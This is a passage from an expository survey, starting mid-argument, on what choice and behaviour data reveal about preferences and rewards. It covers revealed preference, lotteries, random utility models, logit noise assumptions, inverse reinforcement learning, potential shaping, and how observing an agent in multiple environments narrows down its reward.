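Some of these bounds depend on assuming concavity, which a finite record of choices from linear budgets can never refute. Without that assumption, the comparison between (4, 0) and (3, 3) would be open too, because a shopper who dislikes mixing fruits could make the same two purchases and still prefer four apples to three of each.

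### What more data buys

Observing more purchases shrinks the open region but may not eliminate it. In *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, Mas-Colell (1977) assumed that an observer knows the whole demand function, meaning what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. He found a continuous demand function that two different continuous preferences generate, and a regularity condition that rules out such cases. In *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory*, Hosoya (2022) calls demand "income-Lipschitzian" if, within any bounded range of positive prices and incomes that stays away from zero, there is a limit on how much purchases can change per extra dollar of income. Under this condition, only one continuous, monotone and strictly convex preference generates the demand function.

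To see why the condition matters, consider how an observer could recover a ranking from demand. Suppose a shopper always spends half the money on each fruit. Apples cost $1 and bananas $4, and the shopper has $16, which buys (8, 2). If bananas become a cent cheaper, the shopper needs two cents less to stay equally well off, one for each banana. Let m be the money needed when a banana costs p dollars. Then

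dm/dp = bananas bought = m/(2p)

The solution with m = 16 at p = 4 is m = 8√p. At a price of $1, the shopper therefore needs $8, which buys (4, 4). This means (8, 2) and (4, 4) are equally good for the shopper. Hosoya uses an equation of this kind to compute utility functions from demand, defining a basket's utility as the money the shopper would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as with that basket.

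Such an equation can have several solutions if purchases respond too sharply to income. For instance, y′ = √y starting from y = 0 allows y to stay at 0 forever or to grow as t²/4. With several solutions, an observer could draw more than one indifference curve through the same basket. The income-Lipschitz condition prevents this.

Nobody observes a whole demand function, so we also need to know whether preferences fitted to longer and longer records approach the true one. Mas-Colell (1978) gave conditions under which they do for purchases from budgets. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) answers the question for choices between pairs of options and shows how convergence can fail. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the agent always prefers the larger. An analyst fits a utility function that equals 1 at option 0, falls to 0 at 1/k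 and then climbs back to 1 at option 1. If no question involves option 0, this function fits every answer once 1/k is smaller than any option the analyst has asked about. The analyst can keep fitting every answer by raising k as the experiment grows, but the fitted preference then approaches one in which the agent is indifferent between 0 and every other option, although 0 is actually the worst.

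This can happen with any true preference and any sequence of experiments. Some series of preferences always fits all the answers perfectly while approaching total indifference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prevent it with three conditions:

- Every candidate preference is *locally strict*. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as one likes to x and y for which the first is strictly better. This excludes thick bands of indifference.
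- The set of candidates is closed, so a series of candidates cannot approach a preference outside the set.
- The questions eventually cover every pair from a collection of options that comes arbitrarily close to every possible option.

As the record of choices grows, any preferences that fit it then approach the same limit. For baskets of goods, it is enough to assume that more of every good is strictly better and that preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

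The result also extends to agents who make mistakes. If the analyst draws the pairs at random and ties almost never occur, the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest choices converges to the true one. The analyst must assume that the agent picks the better option more than half the time, but does not need to know how the chance of a mistake depends on the pair. The analyst still learns only how the agent ranks the options, not how much better one is than another.

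### Lotteries fix scale and origin

Choices among lotteries can reveal more. Suppose an agent likes apples best and oranges least. An observer offers it a choice between a banana for certain and a lottery that gives an apple with probability p and an orange otherwise. The observer gradually raises p, and the agent switches to the lottery when p reaches 0.6. If the agent maximizes expected utility, and we set the apple's utility to 1 and the orange's to 0, the banana's utility is 0.6.

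Any other function v whose expected value ranks lotteries the same way must satisfy v(banana) = 0.6 v(apple) + 0.4 v(orange). For all three fruits this means

v = c·u + d, with c = v(apple) − v(orange) and d = v(orange)

The observer can choose only the origin d and the positive scale c, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utility of this kind is *cardinal*. The individual numbers still have no meaning, but ratios of differences do. In every such function, the difference in utility between orange and banana is 1.5 times the difference between banana and apple.

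This relies on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Completeness ensures the agent can compare the banana with every lottery, and continuity ensures there is a switching point. Independence and transitivity let the observer replace a banana inside a larger lottery with the equally good 60–40 lottery. So a coin toss between a banana and an orange must be as good as a 30 percent chance of an apple and otherwise an orange.

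An observer can check this last prediction. In Chew's weighted expected utility, a theory that gives up independence, each prize has a weight as well as a utility:

V(p) = Σ u(x) w(x) p(x) / Σ w(x) p(x)

If the banana has weight 2 and the other fruits have weight 1, the agent still switches at 0.6 but treats the coin toss as equivalent to a 40 percent chance of an apple. Real people depart from independence, most famously in the Allais paradox. Lin's *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites such departures as a reason to study theories like Chew's.

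Even when all the axioms hold, the cardinal numbers come from requiring that the utility of a lottery be the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by probability. Cubing the expected utility would rank every lottery the same way but wouldn't meet this requirement. Choices among lotteries also don't reveal whether a banana has a utility of 0.6 because the agent likes bananas nearly as much as apples or because the agent dislikes gambling. All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's probabilities. If the observer doesn't, utilities that vary with the state of the world create further ambiguity.

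Even when a utility function is unique, an analyst may not recover it from data. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, warn that fitted utilities can go wrong even when the fitted preferences are exactly right. Suppose that after k choices an analyst reports utilities of 1 + 1/k, 1 + 0.6/k and 1 for the three fruits. Every report ranks all lotteries correctly, yet the numbers approach 1, 1 and 1, which would mean indifference among all lotteries. For lotteries over money, they show that fixing the utilities of the lowest and highest payoffs at 0 and 1 makes the fitted utilities converge whenever the fitted preferences do, in expected utility and several related theories.

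### When choices vary

People and language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. A *random utility model* explains this with a probability distribution over rankings. The chance of choosing x from a menu D, written ρ(D, x), is the total probability of the rankings that place x above everything else in D. The distribution can describe one agent whose tastes vary or a population of agents with different tastes.

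In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found conditions that such probabilities must satisfy. In the notation of *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023), they concern the quantity

K(D, x) = Σ_{E ⊇ D} (−1)^|E∖D| ρ(E, x)

where E runs over every menu that contains all of D, and |E∖D| is the number of options E adds. If a random utility model is correct, K(D, x) is the probability that x beats everything else in D and loses to everything outside it. A probability can't be negative, so every K must be at least 0.

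Suppose an agent picks the apple 80 percent of the time against a banana and 80 percent of the time against an orange, but only 50 percent of the time when all three are available. For the menu containing only the apple, K is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1. The agent picks the banana over the apple 20 percent of the time and the orange over the apple 20 percent of the time, so no distribution over rankings can make it pick the apple from all three less than 60 percent of the time.

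Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that these conditions are also sufficient. If the observer knows the choice probabilities for every menu and no K is negative, some distribution over rankings generates those probabilities. The theorem is the random-choice counterpart of Afriat's theorem for purchases. Applying it requires a lot of data, because calculating K for a small menu requires the probabilities for every larger menu that contains it.

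### Fishburn's example

With three options, the K values give the probability of each ranking, so at most one distribution fits. With four this is no longer true, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998. Write abcd for the ranking that puts a first and d last. In one population, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In another, half have abdc and half have bacd. The two populations produce the same choice probabilities on every menu:

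| Menu | Choices in both populations |
|---|---|
| a and b, with or without c and d | a half the time, b half the time |
| a with c, d or both, but without b | Always a |
| b with c, d or both, but without a | Always b |
| c and d | c half the time, d half the time |

The two populations have no ranking in common. Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d in the first population, but d to c in the second. An observer who sees only how often people choose each option cannot tell which rankings people hold, or use a person's choice of a over b to predict whether they would choose c or d.

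The choice probabilities determine how many people prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not how many have both preferences. Turansick (2021) shows that Fishburn's pattern is essentially the only way two distributions over rankings can produce the same probabilities.

An analyst could restore uniqueness by excluding some rankings in advance, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the share of rankings an identified model can allow rapidly approaches zero as the number of options grows. Excluding so many rankings needs support from outside the choice data.

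Lotteries offer a less arbitrary restriction. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice probabilities determine the distribution of rankings if every ranking follows expected utility. Lin gives a short proof for money prizes, which also works for the three fruits if everyone likes apples best and oranges least. The share of people who take a sure banana over a probability t of an apple is the share for whom the banana's utility is above t, so varying t reveals the whole distribution of that utility. With more prizes, the observer offers small changes to a lottery that shift several probabilities at once. The answers reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem these determine the joint distribution. Lotteries help because a single choice can involve both of the comparisons that Fishburn's menus separate.

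Lin finds that uniqueness still holds if people also differ in how much they dislike disappointment, but fails for weighted expected utility when there are four or more prizes. Weighted expected utility is also close to expected utility and has few parameters, so neither feature guarantees a unique answer.

### What the logit model adds

Analysts usually want utilities from random choices, not a distribution over rankings. The logit model gets them by applying the softmax rule to one-off choices, which amounts to assuming that each option's utility includes independent noise from a particular distribution (the standard Gumbel). For two options, this gives

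u(x) − u(y) = log( P(x over y) / P(y over x) )

With pairs of options, this is the Bradley–Terry model common in reward modeling. The formula can convert choice frequencies into utility differences only because the analyst has assumed a distribution for the noise.

Suppose an agent picks an apple over a banana 60 percent of the time and a banana over an orange 90 percent of the time. The table shows what these two frequencies imply under four assumptions about the difference between two options' noise:

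| Distribution of the noise difference | Banana–orange gap relative to apple–banana gap | Predicted frequency of apple over orange |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (logit) | 5.4 | 93.1% |
| Normal | 5.1 | 93.8% |
| Uniform | 4.0 | 100% |
| Cauchy (frequent extreme values) | 9.5 | 90.9% |

All four give the same ranking, with the apple above the banana and the banana above the orange, but the distances differ by more than a factor of two. Observing how often the agent takes an apple over an orange could help distinguish them, and if the agent chose the orange even once, that would rule out the uniform case. Telling the logistic distribution from the normal would take thousands of repetitions.

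These calculations also assume that the noise is the same for every pair, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent picks a large apple over a slightly smaller one 95 percent of the time and over a banana 60 percent of the time. The logit formula implies that the difference in value between the two apples is about seven times as large as that between the large apple and the banana. A more natural explanation is that similar things are easier to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) studies models in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are. In these models, a nearly certain choice between similar options can reflect a tiny difference in value.

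Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, points out that any utility function can fit the observed choices given some set of errors, so analysts learn nothing if they allow errors of any size. He therefore looks for the functions that need the smallest errors, without assuming a distribution for them. He applied this method to a survey about restoring streams, forests and bird populations in the Southern Appalachians. The average household's estimated willingness to pay for a set of improvements was between $44 and $210. A mixed logit model, which lets tastes vary between households, had given a single figure of $49.

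That figure lies within Banzhaf's bounds, so it may be right, but its precision comes largely from the model's assumptions. The logit errors averaged about $75 in size. Banzhaf's averaged about $0.75, and 97 percent of the observations needed no error. Most of the randomness in the logit model was therefore not needed to explain the answers.

Analysts can sometimes replace an assumption about noise with better data. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions and after some normalizations, choices determine a utility index if each option has a characteristic that affects only its own utility. A price could be such a characteristic. If a dollar off always adds the same utility and the noise favors neither fruit, the discount on bananas that makes an agent equally likely to choose either fruit measures the original utility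 gap between them in dollars, whatever the exact shape of the noise.

### Comparisons and intensities

A statement about an agent's goal follows from choices only if it is true of every function that fits them. Different statements need different data and assumptions:

| Statement | What makes it true of every fitting function |
|---|---|
| (6, 2) is better than (3, 3) | The two purchases, if more fruit is better |
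| (4, 0) is worse than (3, 3) | The same purchases, if utility is also concave |
| (5, 1) is worse than (3, 3) | Nothing in the record, since fitting functions disagree |
| The orange–banana step is larger than the banana–apple step | Lottery choices and the expected utility form, or an assumed noise distribution |
| People who prefer a to b also prefer c to d | Choices by the same people from both menus |
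| An apple matters more to one shopper than to another | No choices of the kinds above, since each shopper's utility has its own scale |

Some claims that seem to describe the strength of a preference only compare options. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, which implies that it would be about equally likely to choose saving the ten or saving the one. An observer can test this by asking the model to choose, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. The claim that the model values a life in Japan ten times as much as one in the United States is stronger. It follows from the same indifference only if saving ten people in the United States counts exactly ten times as much as saving one, which no ranking of sure outcomes can establish.

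## What can be inferred from actions with long-run consequences?

A gardener may leave a green fruit on the tree because ripe fruit is better or because the gardener enjoys waiting. An action with long-run consequences brings an immediate reward and leads to a new situation with its own value, and the agent's choice depends only on their sum. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe separating the two as the field's fundamental challenge. Economists had already encountered the same problem, using what turned out to be the same model.

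### One model from two fields

Economists analyze actions with long-run consequences using *dynamic discrete choice* models. The classic example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Rust extended Daniel McFadden's logit model of one-off choices to include the future consequences of each action.

Inverse reinforcement learning began with the assumption that the agent always acts optimally. Real demonstrations are noisy, so Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2010. The observer chooses some features, such as the length of a route or its number of turns, and records their average discounted totals in the demonstrations. Many policies would produce the same totals, so the observer picks the most random of them to avoid assuming more than the totals support.

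Rawat and Rust show that this principle leads to the softmax policy of dynamic discrete choice, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Choosing the weights so that the totals match gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, economists' usual method, which picks the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. An early version of Ziebart's method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of a set of Pittsburgh taxi routes that the researchers held back for testing.

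In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a similar equivalence that also covers infinitely many states and actions. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the same rewards as a method that looks for the reward under which the demonstrations come closest to the best achievable result.

### Deriving the softmax policy

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the shared model from each field's assumptions. In the economists' version, the random amounts that only the agent sees are bonuses ε(a), one for each action. They are independent, average zero and follow the Gumbel distribution. With their scale σ set to 1, the derivation has four steps:

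1. The agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). As before, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.
2. Apart from a constant that makes the average zero, a Gumbel bonus is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that Q(s,a) + ε(a) is below x for every action is therefore exp(−e^(−x) Σ_a exp Q(s,a)). This is the same distribution shifted by log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), so the best available sum has that average. It is the value of the state, V(s).
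3. Integrating over the possible values of the winning sum gives the probability that action a wins, which is exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b). This is the softmax rule.
4. Since Q includes the value of the next state, substituting the formula for V gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) log Σ_b exp Q(s′,b)

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This equation is called the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes an agent without random bonuses, has the maximum of Q(s′,b) in place of the logarithm. The soft equation has exactly one solution for given rewards, transitions and discount factor. If two candidate solutions differ by at most d, the right-hand sides differ by at most βd, so two true solutions must be identical.

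The machine learning version has no hidden bonuses. Instead the agent likes to vary its actions, and chooses probabilities q(a) in each state to maximize

Σ_a q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ_a q(a) log q(a)

The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot increase the expression, so Q(s,a) − log q(a) must be the same for every action. Therefore q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax rule again. Substituting these probabilities into the expression gives log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), the same V(s) as before.

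The two agents therefore behave identically, and no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more natural, since it isn't clear why a person would care about the entropy of their own behavior. Machine learning researchers added entropy because it keeps a learning system trying every action. An observer could distinguish the explanations by recording more of what the agent sees. If hidden bonuses cause the randomness, the agent should then look more predictable, whereas randomness caused by a taste for variety would remain.

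Some methods instead treat the randomness as error. In Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method, the agent applies the softmax rule to the ordinary Q, as if it might make a mistake now but would act optimally afterwards.

### What a policy leaves undetermined

As in the logit model of one-off choices, the logarithm of the odds gives a difference in value:

log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The policy determines how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not the level of Q, because adding 5 to every action's Q in a state leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Each state is like a menu whose options appear on no other menu. The gardener never chooses between picking a ripe fruit and picking a green one, so the record contains no direct comparison of the two.

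To recover a reward function, the observer has to fill in the missing levels. Let v(s) be any guess at the value of each state. Then Q(s,a) must be log π(a|s) + v(s), and the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that every guess v about the states' values produces exactly one reward function this way, and that this reward rationalizes the policy. Guessing zero everywhere gives the log-policy reward. The behavior therefore contains no information about those values.

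Counting parameters gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward table has n × k entries. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The policy therefore leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward table, one per state.

Suppose two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, fit the same policy with state values v₁ and v₂. Subtracting their formulas removes the policy, and writing h for v₁ − v₂ leaves

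r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

A change of this form is called *potential shaping*, and h is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999, when they asked which extra rewards a designer could add without changing the best policy. When the agent moves to s′, it gains βh(s′). One step later it loses h(s′), which is worth βh(s′) today, so the two cancel. Over a whole history, only −h(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, and the agent's actions cannot change this amount.

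The central theorem also follows from this subtraction. If the observer knows the transitions, the discount factor and the noise scale, two reward functions on states and actions produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for entropy-regularized agents.

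Part of this freedom is harmless, because a potential that is the same in every state adds the same amount to every reward, and this changes no prediction about an agent that never stops acting. The scale of the noise creates a separate ambiguity, because doubling both the rewards and σ leaves the policy unchanged. Analysts usually set σ to 1, so a reward of 3 is three times the scale of the noise.

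More data from the same environment does not shrink this set of rewards. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a squared measure of the error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure includes an error only to the extent that it affects the fit, so an error that leaves behavior unchanged adds nothing to it, however many demonstrations the observer collects.

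### Two rewards for the same behavior

Consider an agent with two states, A and B, two actions, "stay" and "move", and a discount factor of 0.9. Its true reward is 1 whenever it acts in B and 0 whenever it acts in A. A potential of 0 in A and 10 in B gives the shaped reward in the last column:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
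| B, stay | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| B, move | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |

The true reward describes an agent that likes being in B. The shaped reward describes one that likes moving from A to B, dislikes moving back, and is otherwise indifferent to where it is. Under either reward, an optimal agent goes to B and stays there.

A softmax agent also behaves identically under both rewards. Under the true reward, being in B is worth 1 more than being in A, so heading for B has a discounted advantage of 0.9. Under the shaped reward, moving from A to B earns 9 immediately, but being in B is worth 9 less than being in A. Discounting reduces that loss to 8.1, so the advantage is again 0.9. Staying in B has the same advantage over leaving. Under either reward, the agent therefore chooses B from both states with probability e^0.9 / (1 + e^0.9), or about 71 percent.

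Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is, while both reward tables remain unchanged. With the true reward, the agent learns to use the opposite actions and still heads for B 71 percent of the time. With the shaped reward, it can earn 9 at every step by choosing "move" in A, which now keeps it there. An optimal agent then remains in A forever, and a softmax agent leaves A about once in 27 million decisions. Someone who had fitted the shaped reward to the original behavior would therefore predict that the agent almost never leaves A, when it actually heads for B most of the time.

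The two rewards also imply different behavior when the agent's patience changes. If the discount factor falls to 0.5 and the actions keep their original effects, the true reward implies that the agent moves from A to B only 62 percent of the time, because it cares less about the future. The shaped reward implies 99 percent, because the agent collects the 9 immediately and gives little weight to B being worth less.

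The prediction after the exchange is wrong because the observer attached the 9 to the action "move". If the observer had attached it to arriving in B from A, the 9 would have gone to whichever action now leads from A to B, and the observer would have predicted that the agent still heads for B. The observer cannot tell from the original record which is right, because "move" in A always led to B.

Some questions have the same answer under every shaped reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out that shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies stays the same. Under both tables, an agent that starts in A earns 9 more by going to B and staying there than by remaining in A. An observer can also predict how the agent would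 respond if one of its actions became unavailable, as when a platform removes an option, provided the remaining actions work as before. Neither result holds in general once the transitions or the discount factor change.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the freedom by assuming the reward of one *anchor action* in each state. In Rust's bus study, the anchor is replacing the engine. The calculation has three steps:

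1. For the anchor action, the softmax rule gives Q = V(s) + log π(anchor|s). The soft Bellman equation gives the same Q as the assumed reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Setting the two equal yields one linear equation per state, and together these determine V.
2. The observed probabilities then give Q for all the other actions.
3. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from each Q leaves the reward.

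Suppose the observer of the two-state agent assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both states. The agent stays in A 28.9 percent of the time, and −log 0.289 is 1.24, so V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + 1.24. This makes V(A) about 12.4. In B the agent stays 71.1 percent of the time, which makes V(B) about 3.4 in the same way. The reward for moving from A is then

V(A) + log 0.711 − 0.9 V(B) = 12.41 − 0.34 − 3.07 = 9.0

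and the reward for moving from B comes out at −9.0. The observer has recovered the shaped reward exactly. The only mistake was to assume that staying in B has a reward of 0 when it is really 1, and after the exchange of actions that mistake reverses the prediction.

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", because it excludes no softmax policy. Support for it must therefore come from outside the record.

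Sometimes the situation provides that support. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction. Readers can always stop, and the researchers assume that stopping has a reward of 0 and no further consequences. Using this assumption, they estimated what readers gained from each episode and predicted the effects of different paywalls.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough for an observer to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, without knowing the reward of any single action. The observer can get these averages from a separate data set if it records rewards for actions drawn from a known policy.

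Other researchers assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, this recovers the true reward up to a constant, because shaping with different potentials in A and B would violate the assumption. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can be tested. It implies that the agent heads for B equally often from both states, so it would be refuted if the agent moved from A to B 71 percent of the time but stayed in B 90 percent of the time.

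Justin Fu and colleagues used this idea in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their method trains a network to distinguish the demonstrations from the system's own behavior, and splits the network's score into a reward and a potential. A simulated four-legged ant with a reward learned this way learned to crawl in a new way after the researchers disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an earlier adversarial method, which doesn't make the split, failed completely.

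Kang shows that the guarantee behind the split requires deterministic transitions, states that are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium, in addition to a reward that depends only on the state. The reward assumption would also be wrong for the gardener, who gains from picking a ripe fruit, not from standing next to one.

### Why perfect behavior reveals less

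An agent that always takes its best action reveals which action has the highest Q, but not how much higher it is than the others. An optimal agent goes to B and stays there whether the reward in B is 1 or 1,000. A softmax agent heads for B 71 percent of the time if the reward is 1 and about 86 percent of the time if it is 2, so an observer can estimate the reward from how often the agent fails to head for B.

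Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every reward function that fits an optimal policy. The observer may choose any value Ψ(s) for each state. An optimal action must have an expected reward of exactly Ψ(s) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) Ψ(s′), and any other action may have any expected reward below the formula's value for that action. So the observer can freely choose one number per state, as with potential shaping, and also one for each inferior action, limited only from above.

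This result assumes that an agent with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. Otherwise, an action that the agent never takes could still be as good as the one it does take, so a constant reward would fit the observed behavior.

The missing information matters when developers train a system on the inferred reward, because training may produce an imperfect policy. Suppose moving out of B had a reward of −5 instead of 1. The best policy would be the same, but the ranking of worse ones would change. Starting from A, an agent that moves at every step earns a total of about 4.7 under the original reward and −24 under the new one, while an agent that stays in A earns 0 under both. An observer who saw only optimal behavior could not tell which of these two policies is better.

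Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this problem arises in every environment except those with one state and two actions. In all other environments, some reward functions share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. By contrast, an observer who sees a softmax policy can infer how the reward function ranks all policies in that environment.

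As with one-off choices, noise is this informative only if the observer knows its distribution. The observer must also see the rare actions often enough to estimate their probabilities. An agent that leaves A once in 27 million decisions will look perfectly consistent in any ordinary record, although in theory an observer could infer from its mistakes exactly how much it prefers to stay.

### What each kind of data leaves open

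Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose the gardener's reward for waiting beside a green fruit were 1,000 if the fruit ripened and −1,000 if it did not. If both outcomes were equally likely, the average would be 0, which is the true reward for waiting. The gardener would behave identically, because only the average affects Q. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves these averages *S′-redistribution*. Such a change can also assign any reward to a transition that cannot happen.

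They classify what remains undetermined after unlimited data of several kinds, including comparisons in which a person says which of two histories is better. A history can be complete, running from a possible starting state onward, or it can be a fragment of any length:

| Kind of data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-values of a known policy | Redistribution |
| Softmax policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
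| Optimal policy | Both of these, and by how much each inferior action falls short |
| Total rewards of complete histories | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state |
| Softmax comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | The same shaping, and the scale of the reward |
| Softmax comparisons of fragments | Nothing |
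| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |

The rows about histories do not cover rewards for transitions that are impossible or that the agent can never reach. The classification groups agents that make errors with agents that value entropy, because their policies leave the same things about the reward undetermined.

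Comparisons of complete histories do not distinguish the true reward from a potential-shaped one, because shaping changes each history's total only by the potential of its starting state. Comparing fragments of histories does reveal the shaping. For example, the single step from A to B has a reward of 0 in the true table and 9 in the shaped one. Someone comparing this step with an empty fragment, which has a total of 0, would be indifferent under the true reward but would almost always prefer the step under the shaped one.

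Error-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because, like choices among sure outcomes, they show which results are better but not by how much. In an environment that involves chance, the best action can depend on the size of these differences, so a reward that gets only the order right may lead to the wrong policy. Every other kind of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

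No such guarantee holds once the environment changes. Suppose the chance that a green fruit ripens in a week falls from 50 to 49 percent. The redistributed reward for waiting now averages 0.49 × 1,000 − 0.51 × 1,000 = −20, so under that reward the gardener should pick every fruit green, although under the true reward the gardener should keep waiting. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transitions change, redistribution can give the fitted reward any average.

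Skalse and Abate strengthen this with a measure of the distance between reward functions, which is 0 if two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. After any change in the transitions, however small, there are pairs of reward functions that both fit the old behavior but are arbitrarily close to distance 1 from each other. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

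These theorems describe the worst case. A fitting method that favors small or simple rewards would not choose 1,000 and −1,000 for a gardener who is merely waiting. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action would also exclude that example, but the shaped reward of the two-state agent meets this requirement and still fails when the actions change. Both exclusions depend on assumptions about what rewards look like, since the gardener's behavior fits both rewards equally well.

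## Which extra observations narrow down the possible goals?

Suppose one shopper always spends 60 percent of the budget on apples, while another always wants three apples for every banana. With $10 to spend, apples at $1 and bananas at $2, both buy six apples and two bananas. With $20, both buy twelve apples and four bananas. Their purchases differ only when relative prices change. If apples cost $2 and bananas $1, the first shopper buys three apples and four bananas with $10, while the second buys about 4.3 apples and 1.4 bananas.

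When actions have long-run consequences, changing either those consequences or how much the agent cares about the future can serve the same purpose as changing prices.

### A second environment

Take the two-state agent again, which earns 1 for acting in B and 0 for acting in A, and heads for B 71 percent of the time. Apart from an added constant, the rewards that fit this behavior differ by a single number h:

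| State and action | Reward |
|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 |
| A, move | 0.9h |
| B, stay | 1 − 0.1h |
| B, move | 1 − h |

The true reward has h = 0, and the shaped reward that misled the observer has h = 10. In the original environment h has no effect on behavior. If the two actions swap effects, the log-odds of heading for B become 0.9(1 − 2h). If instead the discount factor falls to 0.5, they become 0.5 + 0.4h. Either change therefore lets the observer work out h from how often the agent heads for B:

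| h | Original environment | Actions swapped | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| 10 | 71% | Almost never | 99% |

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for softmax agents. Each of two environments has its own set of rewards that fit the agent's behavior, and the true reward is in both sets. Rewards within a set differ by potential shaping. If the only shapings that match across the two environments come from constant potentials, the sets share just one reward, up to an added constant.

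The second environment also makes the model testable. Four probabilities describe the two-state agent's behavior across both environments, while the reward has only three free numbers once we ignore the constant. After the swap, every reward in the table would make the agent head for B equally often from both states. If it did so 71 percent of the time from A and 90 percent from B, no reward could fit both records.

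Identification can still fail in practice if the environments are too similar. If the discount factor falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent heads for B 71 percent of the time when h is 0 and 73 percent when h is 10. Telling these two values of h apart takes thousands of decisions. Cao and colleagues give a way to measure how sensitive identification is to small errors.

The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it could also depend on the next state, the two records would involve entirely different rewards, because "stay" in A always led to A before the swap and always leads to B afterwards. We could then learn nothing about the old rewards from the new behavior.

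### Do the environments differ enough?

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can easily check. It assumes that the observed agents, which it calls experts, all have the same reward function.

For each state and action, the reward calculated from one expert's behavior must equal the reward calculated from the other's, which gives one equation. The unknowns are the values of the n states, which may differ between the two experts' environments, so there are 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward shifts all the values without changing behavior, so the equations can never determine all the unknowns. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent, meaning their matrix has rank 2n − 1. For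 three experts, the required rank is 3n − 1.

The two-state example has four equations, and three are independent, as required. Rolland and colleagues also tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. In practice, observers must estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test that allows for estimation error.

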